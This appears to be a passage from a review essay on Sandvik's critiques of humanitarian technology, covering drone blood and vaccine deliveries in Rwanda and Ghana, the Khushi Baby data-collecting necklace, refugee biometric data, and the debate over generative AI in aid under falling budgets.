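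Knowledge at Wharton's *How Rwanda Is Using Drones to Improve Health Care* reports that hospital deaths from severe bleeding after childbirth fell by 51 percent, and deaths among trauma patients by 30 percent. Hospitals also threw away 40 percent less blood. Deaths fell mainly at hospitals near the drone bases, which began giving more transfusions, especially of products they could not store, such as platelets. Distant hospitals wasted less blood but did not see the same improvement in survival. The research had university funding, though one author works for Rwanda's health ministry.

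These results came years after the service began. When *Using the Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Delivery Decision Tool* surveyed the field around 2019, none of the routine drone delivery projects had yet published anything on its effect on health care. The claim that deployment came before the evidence therefore still holds, even though this deployment saved lives. Rwanda's hospitals are also a poor example of experiments on people in crisis, because the government chose the service for an ordinary health system.

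### The price of drones in Ghana

Evidence from Ghana, where Zipline started in 2019, is more plentiful and less reliable. *Current and potential uses of drones in healthcare delivery in sub-Saharan Africa* (Adjei-Banuah, Ismaguel and colleagues, 2026) found 29 publications, 16 of which covered Ghana. One study in the Ashanti region reported a 56 percent fall in maternal deaths. Estimates of lives saved by vaccine deliveries ranged from four children to 727 people in a single region, though these may not measure the same thing. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality, and they treat the findings as starting points for research. They also report that Zipline hired clinical staff away from the health service.

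Some of the research comes from Zipline. Pedro Kremer and Florence Haruna, who co-wrote the Ashanti study, also worked on *Cost-Effectiveness of Aerial Logistics for Maternal and Newborn Health* (2025), whose authors include several members of Zipline's monitoring and evaluation staff. Their employment does not make the findings wrong, but it makes independent work like the Rwandan study more valuable.

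The warning about scarce resources fits Ghana well. In December 2025 the health minister, Kwabena Mintah Akandoh, said the country was paying Zipline $88,000 a month for each of six centres under a "take-or-pay" contract, which charges for capacity whether or not anyone uses it. An audit had classed only 4 percent of deliveries as emergencies and 12 percent of service areas as hard to reach, according to Rainbow Radio's *Ghana pays $528,000 monthly to Zipline under a take-or-pay contract* (2025). In Rwanda, by comparison, 40 percent of blood deliveries in the study period were for emergencies. Zipline denied misuse and called non-medical deliveries "extremely rare", MyJoyOnline reported.

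A week before the minister spoke, an opposition member of parliament had said three centres would close because the government owed 175 million cedis, as Arthur-Mensah (2025) reported in *Three Zipline centres to halt operations over alleged government debt*. Launch Base Africa's *Zipline chases US scale with fresh 200m* (2026) put the debt at $16 million. Both politicians had reasons to present the figures as they did. Routine deliveries can also be worth paying for, since a clinic that runs out of vaccines has to send children home. Judging whether the contract was good value would require comparing it with the vans, storage or staff the same money could have bought, the comparison Sandvik and colleagues asked for in 2017.

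The same comparison applies to donors. *State Dept grants $150M to Zipline to triple African drone operations* (Igoe, 2025) reports that the US State Department awarded Zipline up to $150 million in November 2025 to expand in five African countries. *Zipline Hires Uber Executive to Lead Expansion Across Africa* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that the company now plans at least 20 more African centres within two years. The US government also cut $200 million from groups that had provided food and health services in Rwanda, according to an NPR report carried by WRKF (2026). Good results for urgent blood deliveries do not show that drones are a better use of money than the food and health services that lost funding.

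Zipline's founder was partly right about the American market, as the company now delivers restaurant meals in Arkansas. This fits the claim that drone makers saw Africa as a way to reach customers at home, but it does not prove that the African flights made the American deliveries possible. Ghanaian politicians could debate the contract in public and threaten to cancel it, while refugees in Dadaab had no comparable power over the company that supplied the scanners.

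### Remedies and a warning

Sandvik and colleagues derive their remedies from the humanitarian principles. "Do no harm" would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use a tool, and any publicly funded project would have to meet that burden. Humanity would require agencies to judge how much suffering the tool relieves compared with other forms of aid, and to give affected people a way to hold its users to account. Neutrality and impartiality would require agencies to be open about how they assess needs and choose tools. Independence would require them to investigate who gains from the tool economically, politically or militarily. Sandvik and colleagues also argue that agencies should analyse in advance what their legal position would be if the tool succeeded and if it failed.

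The burden of proof is the hardest of these to apply. Rwanda could not have shown in 2016 that drones would reduce deaths, because no country had run such a service. A strict rule would have stopped a project that turned out to save lives. Elsewhere in the article, the authors treat proof of earlier results as one factor to weigh, which would allow a limited start with independent measurement and a plan for stopping. Rwanda opened one drone base in 2016 and a second in 2019, and this gradual expansion later allowed researchers to measure the effect.

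In a follow-up essay, *From Principle to Practice*, McDonald, Sandvik and Jacobsen (2017) called for ways to measure success and failure and for suitable ethical frameworks. Elrha's *Principles and ethics* now offers humanitarian innovators some guidance, requiring experiments to follow "do no harm" and organisers to look for unintended effects in advance. In *Five Ethical Principles for Humanitarian Innovation*, Batali, Christopher and Drew describe an approach from UNHCR and a refugee-led organisation that is meant to give refugees control of the experiment. Neither document provides a court or independent body that could order compensation for an injured person.

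Sandvik and her co-authors foresaw that agencies might adopt such rules and change little else. They warn at the end of the article against reducing harm to a "technical question". An agency could complete every risk assessment without asking whether a political problem needs a technical product, or why people in some countries seem more suitable for a trial than people in others.

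## Data extraction, artificial intelligence and shrinking aid budgets, 2019–2026

In 2017 Sandvik and her co-authors treated data mainly as a risk to people when an agency tried out a new tool. From 2019 she went further and argued that in some projects, collecting data about recipients was becoming the purpose of the aid. Her main example is a necklace for babies in India.

In 2015 UNICEF held Wearables for Good, a competition for wearable devices. UNICEF's *Wearables for Good Use Case Handbook* presented it as a chance "to do good business by doing good" and noted that investors had put over half a billion dollars into wearable-technology start-ups since 2009. One of the two winners was Khushi Baby, a non-profit that grew out of a course at Yale and began work in Udaipur district, Rajasthan, in 2014.

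Khushi Baby's necklace held a chip that could store two years of a child's vaccination records. Health workers could read and update it with a mobile device, even without an internet connection. Mothers helped choose the design, a pendant on a black thread, which many local families believe protects a child from evil.

### How a gift becomes a source of data

In *Wearables for something good* (2020), Sandvik starts with the founders' description of the problem, in which children were dying of preventable diseases in villages with poor services and overworked nurses. The founders accepted that gadgets could not fix structural problems but argued that better data would lead to better care, which made a device that collected data look like the natural solution.

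The device for recording babies' vaccinations later collected data on their mothers and health workers too. The team found that health workers' records were often incomplete and sometimes invented, so it made its checks stricter. From 2017 it introduced thumbprints for mothers and health workers, and it planned facial recognition for infants. Location and time data let officials check whether a nurse had seen a patient.

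By 2019 Khushi Baby was also offering the platform for chronic disease, HIV treatment, cash transfers and ration cards. It measured its success partly by the number of vaccinations "tracked" and mothers "monitored". Sandvik calls this "dataveillance", the systematic monitoring of people through their data to govern their behaviour, and argues that it had become the project's main product. She also doubts that parents could meaningfully consent to frequent technical changes in a device that the team had designed for people with little digital literacy.

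Finally, Sandvik questions donors' usual presentation of aid as a gift to recipients. If the data have commercial value, as she argues in *Humanitarian Wearables and the Future of Aid in the Global Data Economy* (Sandvik, 2020), the family wearing the device is supplying the valuable product. She suggests elsewhere that the data could count as a gift from the family or as unpaid labour.

The commercial part of this argument is the weakest, because Sandvik puts it conditionally and does not show that anyone sold the data. She worked from published documents and did not interview families, though she sent the Khushi Baby team a draft for comment. The published documents support her account of how the system's scope grew.

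### What happened to the children's health

If aid is shifting from providing services to collecting data, children should be getting little in return for their data. The results of the project's own trials are mixed. The first, in 2015 and 2016, compared the necklace with a sticker holding the same kind of chip. The necklace did not significantly improve the timeliness of vaccinations, with or without reminder calls.

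The second trial compared areas using the whole Khushi Baby system with areas using only paper records. Nagar, Ambiya and colleagues (2020) report in *Impacts of a novel mHealth platform to track maternal and child health* that the system raised full vaccination by 12.2 percentage points and reduced moderate acute malnutrition by 4 points, before adjustment for other differences. They found no significant effect on hospital admissions or infant deaths. The full report came out five months after Sandvik's article.

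These benefits are real, but the necklace may not have caused them. The system also included automated calls to families and field staff who supported the nurses, and nurses were less likely to use the app when those staff were absent. At the end of the trial, 78 percent of mothers still had the pendant, the same share that still had the paper card in the other areas. The organisation designed and analysed the trial itself and acknowledged the risk of bias.

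In one finding that fits Sandvik's worry, observers recorded that nurses in the Khushi Baby areas completed 68 percent of the required check-up and recording steps for pregnant women, compared with 75 percent elsewhere. There was no such gap for infants, and nurses in the paper-only areas saw more returning mothers, which may explain part of the difference. Nurses with the app also still had to fill in the state's paper registers, so they recorded much of the same information twice.

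Khushi Baby later grew far beyond vaccination. Rajasthan's government made it a technical partner in a scheme that included a statewide health census, according to *Improving government health services and data collection*, a summary by 3ie, which funded the second trial. Ducharme and Savanur (2023) reported for the vaccine alliance Gavi, in *Revolutionising immunisation through digital healthcare in Rajasthan, India*, that 70,000 community health workers had used Khushi Baby's platform to track 40 million people by 2023. A midwife told the pair that she used to enter the same person's data three times and could now care for more people. Gavi funds Khushi Baby, so it had a reason to choose favourable accounts.

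Khushi Baby's *Programs* page also lists more than 10,000 home visits in Udaipur and over 1,000 cases in which its staff escalated a patient's care. Sandvik was right that the data collection would keep expanding, but here it expanded alongside health services and probably improved some of them. Rajasthan has a working public health system, so the case is weak evidence of what happens in a refugee camp.

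### Digital bodies and pooled records

In *Humanitarian Extractivism*, Sandvik (2023) extends the argument to the whole aid system. She uses the term for taking data from aid recipients in ways that shift power to states, companies and aid agencies. She builds on her 2017 article, which described a digital body made up of stored data. People increasingly have to provide such data before they can get aid or protection. For example, a mother who must give a fingerprint to collect food will go without the food if she refuses.

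Sandvik's other main idea is the "centralisation of vulnerability", the risk that agencies create when they gather many people's records in large, connected databases. One example is PRIMES, the system in which UNHCR keeps refugees' registration, identity and case records. Fast explains in a review of the book that PRIMES can exchange data with the systems of governments, other UN agencies and companies. These links may spare refugees from registering again with every agency, but they also create more ways to access the records, which can remain in the system long after the emergency ends.

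When the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in 2017, UNHCR recorded their biometric data and classified them as "Myanmar nationals". Many protested, because the label erased their identity and they feared that their data would be passed to Myanmar's government. The data did reach the government. According to Fast, UNHCR itself shared the data several years later, so stronger protection against hackers would not have prevented the transfer.

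In 2022, hackers breached Restoring Family Links, the ICRC's platform for reconnecting separated relatives. Fast cites the breach as evidence that large humanitarian datasets attract attackers. Pooling records also means that a single security failure exposes more of them. But spreading the same records among many small charities would not necessarily make them safer, since some could not afford good security.

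The ICRC needed better defences, whereas the Rohingya needed the power to stop their data being shared. Fast points out that aid recipients in Ukraine have used the "right to be forgotten" to ask agencies to delete their data. People with that right can limit extraction even when the database stays in place.

### Other critics of "technology for good"

*Technocolonialism: When Technology for Good is Harmful* (2025), by Mirca Madianou, a media scholar at Goldsmiths, University of London, also opens with the Rohingya case. She argues that digital aid reworks colonial relationships between rich and poor countries. According to *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism* (York, 2026), the book draws on more than a decade of research, beginning with a year of fieldwork after the 2013 typhoon in the Philippines. Madianou can therefore report how recipients used technology. For example, two women whom agencies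 had left off an aid list texted community leaders to press them about their exclusion. Sandvik's study of Khushi Baby has no comparable evidence from the mothers.

Sandvik's 2020 article uses the term "data colonialism" for the exploitation of social life as a source of data. Sandvik is cautious about the comparison with colonialism and cites a warning that sweeping claims about data can play down colonialism's physical violence. Bot Populi's *Reading Technocolonialism* explains that theories of data colonialism treat it as a break with earlier colonialism, while Madianou stresses that the old structures persist.

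Richey and Fejerskov's *The Perils of ‘Tech for Good’ Lie in its Politics of Helping* (2024) is about a different group: workers in poorer countries, including people in refugee camps, whose labour makes technology possible. Richey and Fejerskov want technology companies to give up their charitable projects and make their core business fairer. Sandvik criticises aid agencies as well as companies. A fairer core business could improve a data worker's pay, but it would not change a database that UNHCR runs.

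Richey and Fejerskov explicitly criticize "tech for good" in their article. In her 2020 article, Sandvik uses the narrower phrase "ICT for good" to describe writing that makes "frequently utopian claims" about information and communication technology.

### Generative AI as an experiment

Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text and images on request, reached aid workers before most donors had a policy on it. In July 2023, Sandvik and Jumbert found in *AI in Aid* that no major donor country dealt extensively with AI in its humanitarian policy.

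A month later Sandvik described asking two chatbots about herself. Google's Bard credited her with prizes she had never won, and ChatGPT wrongly stated that she had no law degree. She noted that a similar mistake about a doctor working for Médecins Sans Frontières could damage patients' trust. These were early models, but her point about grant applications applies to accurate ones too. AI could help small organisations that cannot afford proposal writers, but if every proposal looks professional, donors may rely more on personal contacts and reputation, which would favour the established agencies.

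In *Ungovernable or Humanitarian Experimentation?*, Sandvik and Lidén (2023) explain why generative AI makes accountability harder. With earlier systems, people usually chose the data and the software analysed them. Generative AI also automates the choice of material and the presentation of results, so an agency may be unable to trace how an answer was produced. Agencies already tend to report to donors more than to recipients. Sandvik and Lidén attribute this problem to inequalities of power and say it "does not have a technological fix".

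Sandvik and Lidén doubt that law will be enough. European legislation may set minimum standards, but the laws of war mainly regulate combat, and legal rules guarantee little in a country in crisis. Agencies also write their own ethical guidelines and weigh them against other interests. Sandvik and Lidén conclude that adopting generative AI amounts to an "unprecedented mainstreaming of humanitarian experimentation", for which agencies must take responsibility.

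This stretches the word "experimentation" further than the 2017 article did. An aid worker who asks a chatbot to shorten a report puts others at little risk. The word fits much better when the output reaches aid recipients, for instance when a chatbot tells a refugee which papers she needs to claim asylum.

Sandvik (2024), in *Framing Humanitarian AI Conversations*, complains that discussions of AI ethics in aid are too similar and too open-ended. She sorts them into four frames: perspectives on technology, "AI imaginaries" (the futures that people expect AI to bring), experimentation and ethics. The asylum chatbot can illustrate how they differ:

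- **Technology:** does the chatbot only deliver information, or does it also change the relationship between the refugee and the agency?
- **AI imaginaries:** is the agency relying on what the chatbot can do now, or on what people hope AI will do?
- **Experimentation:** who bears the risk while the agency finds out whether the chatbot works?
- **Ethics:** does the chatbot raise new moral questions, or do the existing humanitarian principles already cover it?

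In 2024, Sandvik asked whether there should be a special humanitarian AI ethics. In *Calibrating AI/d talk* (2025), she returned to her earlier interest in buzzwords and wrote that talk of AI in the humanitarian sector had reached "peak hype" in 2024.

### The case for AI as budgets fall

By 2026 AI was part of ordinary aid work. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* reports a January survey of 1,729 practitioners in more than 120 countries. Of these, 95 percent had used AI tools for work, but only 9 percent said their organisation had integrated AI widely, and fewer than a quarter had a formal AI policy at work. People who use AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it, so the 95 percent figure could be too high. The gap between individual use and official policy still supports Sandvik and Lidén's concern about responsibility.

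The main argument for AI is that agencies have to help more people with less money. The International Rescue Committee's *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis* says that crises affect nearly 240 million people while global aid is falling, and that the organisation is using AI in 20 projects to reach more people faster. IFHV's *AI in the Era of Humanitarian Reset* gives examples from across the sector, including tools that search crisis reports to find where people need help and models that estimate a disaster's impact before it strikes. The number of projects shows how far AI has spread, but judging its value would require evidence that people got better or faster help than they would have without it.

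Vinck and Pham (2026), in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity". They have a stake in the technology because they co-founded KoboToolbox, a widely used survey platform that uses AI to transcribe and translate interviews. But they take up much of Sandvik's critique and cite her 2014 article with Jumbert, Karlsrud and Kaufmann.

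Vinck and Pham's main fear is "intelligence extraction", in which agencies turn people's experiences into models that those people cannot influence. For example, a system might combine survey answers, locations and reports of abuse to give each household a risk score. A family could lose its aid because of a mistake, without knowing that the score existed. Vinck and Pham also reject asking a language model how refugees would probably answer a question, because refugees have a right to speak and to disagree.

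Vinck and Pham propose that the rules for a tool depend on how it is used. Summarising a public document would need only simple precautions, while deciding which households get help would need human review and a way to appeal. Agencies would ban some uses altogether. Vinck and Pham also favour modest systems that agencies can audit and run offline. They argue that telling overworked staff to give up useful tools without offering a safe alternative only shifts responsibility onto the staff.

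Two other writers in the same journal, Humanitarian Alternatives (2026), disagree about commercial chatbots, arguing that no internal policy can neutralise tools whose design conflicts with humanitarian values. An appeals procedure could correct a wrong decision about a family's rations, but it could not address the chatbots' hidden harm to workers and the environment, which they also criticise.

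### After the collapse of 2025

Aid budgets shrank suddenly in 2025, when the US government stopped funding its aid agency, USAID, and then closed it. Other donors also made cuts. That March, Sandvik wrote in *What Now for Humanitarian Studies?* (2025) that the humanitarian order that followed the Second World War appeared to have ended. She was concerned first about people who were losing food rations, medical treatment and schooling. She also asked what would happen to the aid industry, including the digital systems that closing projects left behind.

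Her third concern was her own field. She had been reviewing academic work that was good but "partly or wholly outdated", because it described a sector that no longer existed. She suggested journals could carry on as before, ask authors to analyse the collapse, or reject outdated work.

When Sandvik wrote about futureproofing in 2016, aid budgets were growing and agencies were competing to look innovative, but an agency that adopts AI in 2026 may be trying to do the work of staff it has dismissed. Her questions about data have become more pressing, because a project that closes may leave fingerprints and case files with nobody responsible for them.

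Public data about crises have declined less than some people feared. *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* (Centre for Humanitarian Data, 2026) estimates that 68 percent of crisis data across 22 operations was available and up to date, down from 74 percent a year earlier. The figure covers information that agencies share openly, so it does not measure how well they protect personal records.

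### Fast's criticism and the "critical friend"

Fast's review, published in February 2026, covers Sandvik's and Madianou's books together with Fleur Johns's *#Help*. Fast finds their analysis convincing but calls it unfinished.

She first objects that all three authors favour negative cases. The same troubling examples recur, such as the links between WFP's and UNHCR's databases and WFP's partnership with the data company Palantir. Most involve huge datasets and the largest agencies. The authors pay less attention to smaller-scale information, such as what recipients say about their needs, and to cases like the text messages that helped responders answer rumours about Ebola. They therefore mostly leave open whether digital technology has helped recipients.

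The Rohingya case is enough to prove that sharing refugees' data can put them in danger. But a handful of bad cases cannot establish Sandvik's general claim that the digital transformation of aid shifts power away from recipients. To support that claim, she would also need to look at projects that gave recipients more control, and at comparable aid without digital tools.

Fast also objects that the books offer few practical steps. She has worked in universities and in humanitarian policy and operations, and has seen practitioners dismiss research as "too academic". Only Madianou proposes reforms, and Fast finds them too vast to be clear. She wanted concrete suggestions like those Mareike Schomerus gives development workers in *Lives amid Violence*.

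In Fast's view, the US cuts make this gap more serious because USAID paid for much of the sector's data infrastructure. Agencies now have to decide which systems and jobs to keep. She thinks abandoning digital technology is impossible, and she fears that recipients will end up with even less protection than they have now. She acknowledges that the books were written before the cuts, and that small practical fixes may not address the deeper problems. Her suggestions include documenting good uses of data and studying how people resist or repurpose technology.

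Sandvik's answer, so far as she gives one, is to act as what she calls an insider and "critical friend" of the sector. She has advised humanitarian innovators on ethics, and she offered the Khushi Baby article to the project's team as an act of "critical friending". On this view, researchers help by asking hard questions early, and the people who run the programmes work out the solutions. Some practitioners welcome this approach. Andrea Düchting of the Centre for Humanitarian Action describes *Humanitarian Extractivism* as an "invitation to dialogue".

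The reply has some merit, and Sandvik's 2017 article with Jacobsen and McDonald did propose several remedies. But private advice helps only the organisations that receive it. Vinck and Pham's distinction between low-risk and high-risk uses of AI is closer to what Fast is asking for, because agencies can apply it without consulting them.
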